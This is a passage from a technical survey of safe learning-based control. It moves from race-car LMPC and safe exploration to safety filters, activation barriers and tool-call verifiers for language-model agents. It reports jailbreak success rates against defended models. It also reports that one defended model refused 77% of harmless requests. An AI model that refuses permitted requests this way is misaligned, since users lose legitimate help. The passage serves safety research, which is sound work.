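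- A state that used to be safe no longer is. Somebody has built a wall across the track since the last lap, or the danger depends on something the car doesn't measure, such as ice.

Error bounds for learned dynamics address only the first of these problems.

### A hole at position 6

In the integer example, the first run visited 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the controller's next plan was 9, 6, 3. Suppose there is a hole at 6 that nobody has listed as a constraint. The system falls into it on the first move of its first improved run. The system had already visited both ends of the plan, the model predicted the move correctly, and the plan satisfied every listed constraint. The LMPC theorems still hold, because they only guarantee that the system satisfies the listed constraints.

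If somebody lifts the system out and restarts it, the controller computes the same plan and the system falls into the same hole, because a failed run changes neither the safe set nor the terminal cost. This repeats on every restart until somebody adds a constraint that excludes position 6.

The designer could instead require every planned state to be a stored one. The system then takes the same route as with one-step plans, 9, 7, 4, 1, 0, at a cost of 4. If the hole exists, this is the lowest possible cost, because a three-move route has to pass through 6. If there is no hole, the rule adds one extra step to every future run.

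### Staying near visited states

With real-valued states, a plan almost never hits stored states exactly, so the rule has to allow states within some distance $r$ of a visited one. With $r = 1$, the rule again allows the hole at 6, because the system has visited 5 and 7. A smaller $r$ slows down learning. For example, a car that has driven at 1.2 m/s and may exceed its previous top speed by only 0.1 m/s per lap needs 18 laps to reach 3 m/s. No value of $r$ is safe by itself, because the edge of a hole may be less than $r$ away from a visited state.

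A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how much an action's effect can differ between neighbouring states. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) assumes that if an action led from $s'$ to $s''$, the same action from a state at distance $d$ from $s'$ leads to a state within $Ld$ of $s''$. An action is safe if all its possible outcomes lie in the current safe set. In the integer example with $L = 1$, the recorded move from 5 to 4 implies that the same action at 6 leads to 3, 4 or 5. All three are stored, so the method would count position 6 as safe. The hole violates the assumption, because a system that has fallen into it doesn't respond to the action like one at 5.

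*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) deals with constraints that are unknown at the start. The algorithm begins with a few state-action pairs known to be safe, uses a Gaussian process to predict which others are safe, and tries only those that it can show to be safe and from which it can return. The paper tests the algorithm on a rover exploring an unknown map. The method works for hazards that build up gradually, such as a slope that gets steeper, but it gives no warning of a hole with a sharp edge.

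According to *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), research on exploration with unknown constraints deals mainly with finite sets of inputs, while predictive control with a terminal set can keep a system safe but usually lacks guarantees about exploration.

### When a safe state stops being safe

If a barrier goes up at position 4 after the first run, the store still lists 4 as a safe state with a cost-to-go of 4, and the route 9, 7, 4, 1, 0 runs into the barrier. The racing controller uses only the last two laps, which limits how old its data can be, but the car still hits the barrier on the first lap after the change.

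A controller could also watch for signs of change. MASTER, a leading method for learning in changing environments, restarts its learning whenever a statistical test raises an alarm. *DARLING* (2026) calculates that this test can't raise an alarm before about $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ episodes, even in problems with finitely many states. The paper also reports an apparently unfixable error in the proof of MASTER's performance bound. Even a fast test would need data collected after the change, and the first such data may come from a crash.

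Hidden variables can cause the same problem even when nothing changes permanently. Suppose position 4 is a drawbridge that is open on one run in twenty, and the controller measures only the position. There is about an even chance that the bridge will be closed on all of the first 13 runs. If it is, every recording will show position 4 as safe, although one visit in twenty would fail.

### What a clean record proves

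If the bridge opens at random, independently on each run and always with the same probability $p$, past crossings do provide a bound on the risk. The probability of $n$ crossings without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the largest $p$ for which such a record would still have a probability of at least 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

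| Visits without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound is weaker than it looks. At a failure rate of 1%, the next 300 visits have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. A run of visits without a failure is therefore compatible with a failure being very likely in the next run of the same length.

A learning controller also violates the assumptions behind the bound:

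- The distribution changes. After each lap the controller drives differently, so 300 laps at 1.2 m/s say little about a lap at 3 m/s. In the integer example, even a million repetitions of the first run would provide no evidence about position 6.
- The runs aren't independent. Each lap determines where the controller drives on the next one, and laps on the same afternoon share the same weather and tyres. If the danger is ice, 300 laps on one warm day amount to a single observation.
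- The controller selects states by their record. Suppose 100 states each have a failure rate of 10% and the system has visited each of them ten times. About 35 of them will have a clean record by luck, and a controller that prefers clean records will plan through these.

An operator can restore the assumptions by freezing the controller and driving 300 test laps under conditions drawn at random from those expected in use. The 1% bound then applies to that version of the controller, but each update requires new tests, and the tests can end in a crash.

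### Exploring only where there is a way back

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) observes that an agent exploring at random without prior knowledge has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable. This is acceptable if the agent can recover. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that it can, by treating the environment as *ergodic*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other.

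Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, drop this assumption and build recovery into the definition of safety. An exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if the agent, when recalled at a random time, gets home with probability at least $\delta$. A single return policy must achieve this across all the worlds the agent considers possible. Suppose the way back from some state is on the left in one world and on the right in another, and a wrong turn is final. Entering that state is unsafe because, although both worlds have a way back, the agent can't tell which one to take.

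They also argue that safety is a property of policies, not states. For example, if each crossing of a slippery patch carries a 1% risk of getting stuck, one crossing may be acceptable, but 100 crossings give the agent a 63% chance of getting stuck. A list of safe states can't distinguish between these cases. The sampled safe set avoids the problem only because, with exact dynamics, its stored routes carry no risk.

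Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in all cases. Their own algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They tested it on a simulated Mars rover that could slide down steep slopes but climb only up to 5 degrees. The rover had 15,000 time steps in an area of two square kilometres:

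| Required probability of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain (entropy) |
|---|---|
| none | 3,214 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 98% | 7,680 |

Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than any of the cautious versions. With a 100% safety requirement, it couldn't explore at all. The rover learned the most at the 70% setting, but that setting also permitted up to a 30% chance of losing it.

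The rover had no accurate map of the terrain, but it had a rule for which terrain is dangerous. It could also measure heights from a distance, and Moldovan and Abbeel consider it critical for safety that an agent can learn about places before visiting them. Neither the rule nor the measurements would help against a kind of hazard missing from the model, such as soft sand.

The agent's initial beliefs also affect how close it goes to unsafe states. In a test in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent with more accurate beliefs regularly passed right next to an unsafe cell, where it could slip in, while an agent with less accurate beliefs stayed one cell further away. The first agent's better knowledge let it use more of the permitted risk. With a stricter limit, the well-informed agent almost never entered an unsafe cell and still approached the best performance faster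 than any other version.

### Agents that try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that a common goal of learning theory is incompatible with survival. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its performance approaches the best still possible from its current situation. This is a modest demand, since even an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as the trap allows.

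By the theorem, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or eventually stop having a recurring chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, which is Cohen and colleagues' term for being so restricted that it can't destroy itself. They assume that no sequence of actions in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever.

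The proof relies on the fact that an asymptotically optimal agent must try every behaviour infinitely often. If it stopped trying one, there would be a possible environment that matches everything it has seen, but in which one more try would bring maximal reward forever, so the agent would not be optimal there. If a behaviour has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent survives 500 tries with a probability of at most about 0.7%, and this probability goes to zero as the tries continue.

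LMPC isn't guaranteed to be optimal in every environment, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It explores only where the planned cost is lower, but even that can destroy it, as the hole at 6 shows. The theorem does rule out fixing LMPC's local optima by letting the controller keep trying every route in case one is better.

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose *Mentee*, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. They prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero and that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. In a simulated grid where each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on 6.7% of the steps and earned more than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. The guarantee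 doesn't rule out traps entirely, because Mentee may still walk into one when it acts on wrong beliefs.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent whose only goal is to avoid irreparable harm. At each step $t$ it receives an input $x_t$ and either picks an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what to do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The *regret* is the gap between the mentor's product and the agent's:

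$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. Standard learning theory only asks that the average loss per step go to zero, which is too weak here because small risks add up over many steps. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to go to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows, and the share of steps with a question to do the same. The agent never observes the payoffs, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe has happened and not how likely it was.

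#### Why this is impossible in general

If the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1. In that case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

The proof divides the range of inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose the agent takes a million steps across 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions. It has no information about at least 9,000 sections and picks the wrong action in about half of them. With one of the payoff functions the proof allows, a wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Over the million steps, these risks leave the agent with only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

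#### When it becomes possible

The positive result needs further assumptions.

- *Local generalization.* If the agent copies what the mentor did for a similar input $x'$, the probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's own choice by at most $L\,|x - x'|$.
- *A simple mentor.* The mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of answers. The rule "brake above a certain speed" has a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold makes the car brake at 10 m/s but not at 20. In the impossibility proof, the dimension grows with the number of sections.
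- *Inputs that aren't too concentrated.* Each input comes from a distribution that doesn't put too much probability on any small region. If an adversary can pick the inputs freely, the class must have finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter condition that even simple thresholds on a continuous range violate.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers that weight when the policy disagrees with the mentor on randomly timed questions. At each step it picks a policy according to the weights. It takes the policy's proposed action only if the mentor has chosen the same action for a nearby input, and otherwise asks the mentor.

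The weights limit how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the distance check limits how much each difference can cost. The total risk is at most the product of the two. With inputs that are single numbers and $L = 1$, the bounds grow as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Steps | Mistakes | Risk per mistake | Total added risk | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 32% |
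| 1 million | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 3% |

In the integer example, the agent at 9 would not move to 6 without asking, because it has never seen the mentor make such a move from nearby. A mentor who has seen the hole can therefore protect the agent even if nobody has written down the constraint. The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, however, so it would not help if the mentor hadn't seen the hole either.

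Sharp edges are again a problem. Suppose positions are real numbers, a move of 3 is fatal from 9 but safe from every position above 9, and the mentor makes the move only where it is safe. Copying the move at 9 is then fatal, however close the mentor's position was to 9, so no finite $L$ exists. Plaut and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary, because without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even with finite VC dimension and well-spread inputs.

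### Irreversible moves without a reset

In that model, the agent and the mentor face the same inputs, and the only goal is safety. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to an agent that also wants reward, whose actions determine which states it reaches, and that cannot start over. The paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state but then follows a separate path. This standard is stricter than asymptotic optimality, under which an agent that has ruined its prospects can still count as successful.

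An agent may have to choose between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot know which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee success without help or further assumptions.

The proof uses three reductions. The first turns an ordinary learning algorithm, which receives feedback at every step, into one that asks for feedback only at random steps. The second adds a rule to ask in unfamiliar states, which produces an algorithm that avoids catastrophe. The third shows that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe for every admissible payoff function also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, because the payoffs can be chosen to measure how far the agent's actions shift the states it reaches away from the mentor's. If the total added risk is at most $R$ and the reward per step is at most 1, the agent loses at most $(T+1)R$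 in reward over $T$ steps. With $R = 0.01$, that is about 1% of the maximum reward.

The number of questions grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of state variables. For a car with six state variables, that is 37% of the steps in a million-step run, again ignoring constants. The share falls to 1% only after $10^{28}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that initial data could greatly reduce the number of questions. They assume that the agent observes the full state and measures the distance between states perfectly, so their theorem doesn't cover the drawbridge.

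### Learning without a mentor

When no mentor is available, the agent in *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) can abstain from acting instead. It has a baseline policy that is beneficial for familiar inputs, and it learns only where it can guarantee that an error wouldn't be catastrophic. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its average regret goes to zero. The paper proves that no algorithm can achieve this if every input is far from familiar ones. A moving car can't abstain simply by doing nothing, so the designer would still have to supply a backup policy.

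When failures are harmful but recoverable, it can be enough to limit their number. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, consider a choice among several machines, some unsafe. Their algorithm discards every unsafe machine with probability 1, and the expected number of unsafe trials stays below a constant however long the algorithm runs. Discarding unsafe machines faster means discarding more safe ones by mistake.

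### Inferring a constraint from what experts avoid

Recordings of experts can reveal a missing constraint even when they contain no failures. Suppose an expert who minimises cost drives through states 9, 7, 4, 1 and 0 at a cost of 4, although going through 9, 6, 3 and 0 would cost 3. The missing constraint must rule out 6 or 3. If another expert run stops at 3, the constraint must rule out 6.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, turn this reasoning into an algorithm. It learns the dynamics near the demonstrations and uses them to generate alternative routes with a higher reward than the expert's. A neural network then learns a constraint that permits the expert's states and forbids these alternatives. Under this constraint, the expert's route must also approximately satisfy the mathematical conditions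 for local optimality. Earlier methods needed known dynamics, exploration that might be unsafe, or recordings that might contain violations. In simulations, the new method used only safe demonstrations and recovered constraints better than existing methods that learn from fixed data.

The method assumes that the demonstrations are locally optimal, so it doesn't fit easily with LMPC. In the integer example, LMPC's first run cost 8 and visited every position on a route that costs 4, so no set of forbidden positions could explain it. LMPC's later runs are closer to optimal, but only for the constraints already on the list. The method also requires that the expert had a reason to go near the hazard. Under one of the optimality conditions, a constraint influences a route only where the route touches it, so the method can't detect a hole from the recordings if it is far from every route the expert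 would want to take.

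## Agents that act through text and tools

The controllers described so far set a few numbers, such as a steering angle and an acceleration, whereas a language-model agent acts through text. Its model writes one *token* at a time, each a word or part of a word, and a program turns the result into a click, a command or a message. This *open action space* is too large to list. Meta's Llama 3 models, for example, have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about $10^{51}$ possible texts of only ten tokens.

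### The assumptions of LMPC on three agents

| Question | Shopping | Writing code | Advising a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent measure the full state? | the web page, but not the user's other payments | the files, but not everything on the server | the car's position, but not the driver's attention |
| Does a state recur? | a cart can, but prices change | yes, in a restored copy of the project | almost never |
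| Does every run start from the same state? | no | only if somebody restores the copy | no |
| Can a designer list the actions? | clicks, but not typed text | no | no |
| Is success observable? | the total is, but not whether the goods suit the user | test results are, but not untested bugs | yes, at the end of the trip |
| Can somebody undo the effects? | until checkout | until the code goes into use | no |

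The coding agent comes closest to meeting the guarantee's conditions. If it works on a restored copy of a project, the same commands usually produce the same files, so a recorded run shows a way to the goal. But once the agent has fixed a bug, there is little reason to fix it again at a lower cost, and the next bug is a new task that needs its own first run.

Irreversible effects also prevent runs from all starting in the same state. If a shopping agent messages a seller, the next run begins with that message already sent.

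The recordings therefore can't supply a safe set as they do for a race car. A designer can still ask which states have a safe continuation, but has to find the answer another way.

### A value for the closest approach to failure

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, build a safety filter for language-model agents on this idea. The designer first defines a *failure margin* $\ell(s)$, which is negative in the failure set and otherwise measures the distance to it. For the shopping agent, the margin is the user's budget minus the cart total. The margin depends on what happens in the world, not on the agent's wording, so a polite order that exceeds the budget counts as a failure.

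The agent sees only a text description of the world. The filter therefore works with a *latent state* $z$, the numbers into which a language model encodes the recent observations and actions. The *safety value function* is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best to avoid failure:

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t).$$

The ideal safe set contains every $z$ with $V(z) \ge 0$. In the wall example, the margin is the distance to the wall, and $V$ is the distance that would remain after full braking. At 60 metres and 20 m/s, the car has these two options, among others:

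| Action | Next state | Margin there | Value there | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the speed | 40 m, 20 m/s | 40 | −10 | −10 |
| Brake fully | 40 m, 15 m/s | 40 | 10 | 10 |

The value of an action, $Q(z,a)$, is the smaller of the margin in the next state and the value of that state. The filter allows the agent's action if $Q$ is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action with the highest $Q$. A monitor that checks only whether the next state is a failure would let the car hold its speed, since 40 metres is a comfortable margin.

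Most guardrails for language models can only block an output. Blocking is enough for a chatbot, but a car that receives no steering command keeps moving. Pandya and colleagues therefore compute the monitor and the recovery policy together.

The ideal set also requires $z$ to contain enough information about the world. If two different situations produce the same text, an action counts as safe only if it is safe in both. Pandya and colleagues mention this stricter condition but use a single estimate of the world state.

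### From the ideal set to a trained one

Nobody can compute $Q$ exactly for all texts, so Pandya and colleagues train an approximation, ReGuard, by reinforcement learning in a simulator. They start from Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and train it so that its scores for possible next tokens serve as values of $Q$. At each step they consider only the most likely tokens, which together make up 90% of the original model's probability. This keeps the text readable but excludes any recovery that needs an unusual word.

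Standard learning algorithms need a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which changes the equation to

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s^+) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s^+),\ \max_{a^+} Q(z^+,a^+)\Big\},$$

where $s^+$ and $z^+$ are the next states. Discounting makes the value too optimistic. A car at 49.7 metres and 20 m/s will overshoot by 0.3 metres even under full braking, so its exact value is −0.3. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the equation gives about +0.2, and the filter would count the car as safe. (For tasks with a goal to reach, such as the driving test below, they use another formula, in which discounting lowers the value.)

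The network's own errors add to this. The backup-policy filter of Yun and colleagues simulates the recovery before every decision, while ReGuard relies on a prediction of it. Pandya and colleagues state that they give no formal guarantee, but suggest that one could certify the trained filter afterwards, for instance with conformal prediction.

### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the driving test, a simulated vehicle moved at constant speed along a road 3 metres wide with two round obstacles. The model read a description of the scene and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. Each recovery policy first drove by itself:

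| Recovery policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained on single answers, labelled by that filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on single answers, judged by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B reached the goal in 22% to 23% of runs. None of the general-purpose models was trained for the task, and newer ones may well do better.

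ReGuard's monitor closely matched the filter that had access to the true state on where safety was still possible (an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect). But it detected only 56% of the actions that led to failure under ReGuard's own recovery policy. ReGuard had learned roughly where the ideal safe set lies but not how to stay in it, and a safe set is useful to a filter only together with a policy that keeps the system inside.

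Pandya and colleagues then used the same ReGuard, without retraining, to supervise language models of different sizes, and it gave the highest success rate with each. They also adapted LlamaGuard, a guardrail from Meta that can only refuse. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused. Adding a good recovery policy to LlamaGuard hardly helped, because its monitor looks only one step ahead and intervenes too late.

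The shopping agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The untrained Llama models succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few to tell whether a difference of two carts is real.

In the third test, ReGuard advised a driver in full sentences. Another language model played the driver:

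| Driver | Safe arrival, no advice | Safe arrival, ReGuard | Share of steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Follows only urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 72.4% |

ReGuard received the correct manoeuvre from the filter with access to the true state, so the test mainly measures how well ReGuard phrases a warning. The test doesn't show whether ReGuard could have found the manoeuvre itself, or whether a human driver would have followed the warning.

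The method needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, which Pandya and colleagues call an open challenge for many kinds of agent. A driving simulator can report a collision, but it's much harder to simulate everything that might go wrong after an agent emails a customer. The failure set is also fixed during training, so adding a rule means retraining the filter. That could take days, since training in these tests took between 66 and 150 hours on one graphics processor.

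### Barriers on a model's internal states

Other methods intervene while the language model is still writing. For every token, the model computes a long list of numbers, its *hidden state* $h$. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network $b(h)$ to be positive for safe hidden states and negative for unsafe ones. The training answers are labelled as a whole, so every token of an unsafe answer counts as unsafe, even a harmless opening such as "Sure".

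When $b$ turns negative, their method, BarrierSteer, changes the hidden state. It picks the movement $u$ closest to the model's own that satisfies

$$\nabla b(h)^{\top}u + \alpha\, b(h) \ge 0.$$

This is the condition for a *control barrier function*, a standard tool for keeping a machine inside a safe region. If $b = -1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the value must rise by about 0.01 on the next token, and the required rise shrinks as the violation shrinks. At the minimum required rate, the violation takes 69 tokens to halve, and the model keeps writing during that time. A larger $\alpha$ requires a faster correction.

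A formula computes the movement directly, which takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 milliseconds for the closest earlier method. Designers can also train separate barriers, such as one for each kind of harmful content, and combine them. With 14 barriers combined, the share of harmful answers from one small model fell from 22.77% to 0.86%.

Tran and colleagues measured how often attackers could still obtain harmful answers from four models. An adaptive attack adjusts to the defended model. GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

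| Model | Success of nine standard attacks | Success of an adaptive attack | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The standard attacks use the same nine methods that produced the training data, but with new harmful requests. The adaptive attack was not used in training, and results against it vary far more. Tran and colleagues' claim that usefulness was preserved fits three of the models but not Qwen2-1.5B, which solved only about half as many mathematics problems as before. With $\alpha = 1$, the adaptive attack on that model succeeded only 2.7% of the time, but the model refused 77% of harmless requests, up from 28%.

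If a simple local approximation describes how the hidden state moves, the theorem guarantees that the correction satisfies the barrier condition near the current hidden state. This guarantee is useful only if $b$ captures what makes text unsafe. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to the hidden states and are not worst-case guarantees for the generated text.

#### Keeping a distance from the boundary

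An ordinary barrier allows the system to come arbitrarily close to the edge of the safe region. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a minimum distance. In their example, a toxicity score must stay below 0.5, and $h$ now stands for 0.5 minus the score. The penalty

$$\log\frac{h}{h-0.1}$$

is 0.4 at $h = 0.3$ and 2.4 at $h = 0.11$, and it grows without limit as $h$ approaches 0.1. This is a *barrier Lyapunov function*. The filter adjusts the internal representation of the first token so that the penalty falls whenever $h$ is below a target of 0.3. The theorem then guarantees that $h$ never drops below its starting value or 0.3, whichever is lower.

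The conditions are demanding:

- The toxicity score is a smooth function, and its slope is nowhere zero in the region where the model operates.
- Adjusting the first token can move the last token's representation in every direction. This holds for almost all possible weights at any single point, but the user has to verify it for the particular model throughout the region.
- The start is far enough from the margin and isn't heading towards it too fast.
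- The filter acts continuously and with unlimited strength, and the hidden states never leave the region.

Singh and colleagues tested a model with just two tokens, whose representations moved on a circle. In 150 trials, the score never reached the threshold. The median closest approach was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier, but the filter needed 56 times as much control effort. In 1.3% of trials, $h$ still fell below 0.1, probably because a computer applies the filter in steps while the theorem assumes it acts continuously. Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed language models, which compute in discrete layers and sample tokens at random.

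Both barrier methods also consider only properties of the text. "Order two more" is harmless as text, even if the user's bank balance can't cover the purchase. An agent that spends money would still need a failure margin defined on the account.

### A menu of certified actions

A designer can limit an agent to a menu of safe choices instead of judging actions from an open-ended space. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) give a learning algorithm a menu of feedback laws for a quadcopter, which are rules that compute thrust and torque from the current state. Each law is meant to keep the quadcopter in a safe set. The algorithm only chooses which law to use next, so even random choices are safe if the construction works.

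In simulation, the quadcopter had to fly to a point and hover there. Tsai and colleagues ran each policy 40 times:

| Policy | Unsafe runs | Average reward | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned choices | 0 | −1,873 | 27 |
| 10% random choices | 0 | −1,914 | 206 |
| 30% random choices | 0 | −2,143 | 515 |
| Only random choices | 0 | −2,353 | 987 |

Safety didn't depend on the policy in these runs, but performance did. This is the division of labour the menu is meant to achieve.

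However, the proof has a gap because it uses a separate Lyapunov function for each law, which gives each law its own safe set. Suppose law A keeps $x^2 + 4v^2$ from exceeding 4, and law B keeps $4x^2 + v^2$ from exceeding 4. The state $x = 2$, $v = 0$ is in A's set but outside B's. If the algorithm switches to B there, B only keeps $4x^2 + v^2$ from rising above its current value of 16, so $v$ can reach 4, while A's set allows at most 1. Switching back and forth could therefore carry the system further and further out, even though each law is safe by itself.

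One Lyapunov function shared by all the laws would close the gap. Tsai and colleagues instead require each law to stay in use for a minimum time, which reduces the danger but isn't part of the theorem.

A menu for a shopping agent might contain "add an item if the total stays under the budget" and "remove an item". The agent could still choose badly, but it couldn't overspend, provided the shop charges the listed price. It also couldn't ask a seller for a discount unless the designer had put that action on the menu.

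### Checking tool calls before they run

A less restrictive approach lets the agent write any plan, as long as a separate program can prove that the plan follows the rules. This works for *tool calls*, which are requests to other software in a fixed format, such as "cancel reservation 17".

*Soteria* (2026) attaches a contract to each tool that specifies what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. The verifier follows every branch of the plan and keeps a logical description of all the states that could occur on that branch. Suppose a rule permits cancelling only refundable bookings. On a branch that begins with "if the booking is refundable", the description implies the precondition, so the verifier accepts the call. If the plan lacks that test, the verifier rejects the call, even if the booking happens to be refundable.

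The verifier also checks that every possible execution obeys the policy and that the plan can't get stuck halfway. The last check plays a similar role to recursive feasibility, and the contracts take the place of the dynamics model. Like a dynamics model, a contract can be wrong. If a tool charges a cancellation fee that its contract leaves out, the proof doesn't cover the fee.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, also use a solver to check critical actions against fixed rules. They assume that the agent can neither bypass the checker nor change the rules. Such checks leave the agent far more useful than restricting it to a menu would, because it can combine the tools in ways nobody has listed. But they enforce only the written rules, so they do not identify unmapped failure regions.

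How much a program can check depends on the form of the action. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives the example of editing a file with the instruction "insert after line 12". This instruction contains nothing to compare with the file, so if the line numbers have shifted, the edit goes in the wrong place without an error. An instruction that quotes the neighbouring line would fail the check. When the check is inconclusive, the program has to either refuse the action, which blocks some valid ones, or let it through. The paper assumes that the agent makes mistakes but doesn't try to trick the checker.

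Some preconditions, such as whether the right window is open on a screen, are too vague to prove. For these, *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) asks a model that reads images whether the action should run now, and blocks the action if the probability of "no" reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold blocks more bad actions but also more good ones.

Like LMPC, *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) starts from recorded runs. It builds a filter from an agent's logs of states, actions and outcomes. At a chosen confidence level, the filter limits the probability of irreversible harm during one task of bounded length. This limit holds for every agent that obeys the filter, so a new language model doesn't require a new certificate. But the limit applies to each task separately, so the risk still adds up over many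 tasks.

### No bound on cost from one task to the next

None of these methods bounds the agent's cost. The second LMPC theorem, that no run costs more than the one before, appears to have no counterpart for language-model agents.

Agents that keep notes most closely resemble the LMPC loop. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes how such an agent works through a series of tasks, writes down what it has learned after each one, and looks up relevant notes later. According to the paper, the reward is only an optional input when the agent writes its notes, so lessons from failed runs can be stored without being marked as failures. Even a good note, such as "check the discount page first", doesn't record the next state or the remaining cost. It therefore doesn't provide the fallback plan and planned cost that both inequalities in the LMPC proof need.

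Several results do guarantee improvement of another kind. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), an agent adopts a new version of itself only after an evaluation. With a stated probability, the guaranteed gains of all adopted versions add up, even though each version builds on the last. This requires a fixed reward and a fixed mix of tasks, and it concerns the average over that mix. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are refunds and half are exchanges:

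| Version | Refunds solved | Exchanges solved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| New | 70% | 90% | 80% |

The new version passes, although customers who want a refund are now worse off.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proves that a coding agent's score rises with each round of refinement, again under assumptions and only in expectation. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) proves steady improvement in how consistently a model answers equivalent questions, not in the cost of completing tasks. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) accept a change only if it improves validation results and keeps the agent's capacity (the range of functions it could learn) below a cap. This preserves the usual statistical guarantees for learning from data, but it doesn't bound performance on the next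 run.

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) comes closer by bounding how often a self-trained model gets worse in ways that a single overall score does not show. The bound assumes that the effects of training vary smoothly across contexts. This assumption fails by a wide margin in the paper's own experiments, so the bound gives no guarantee in practice.

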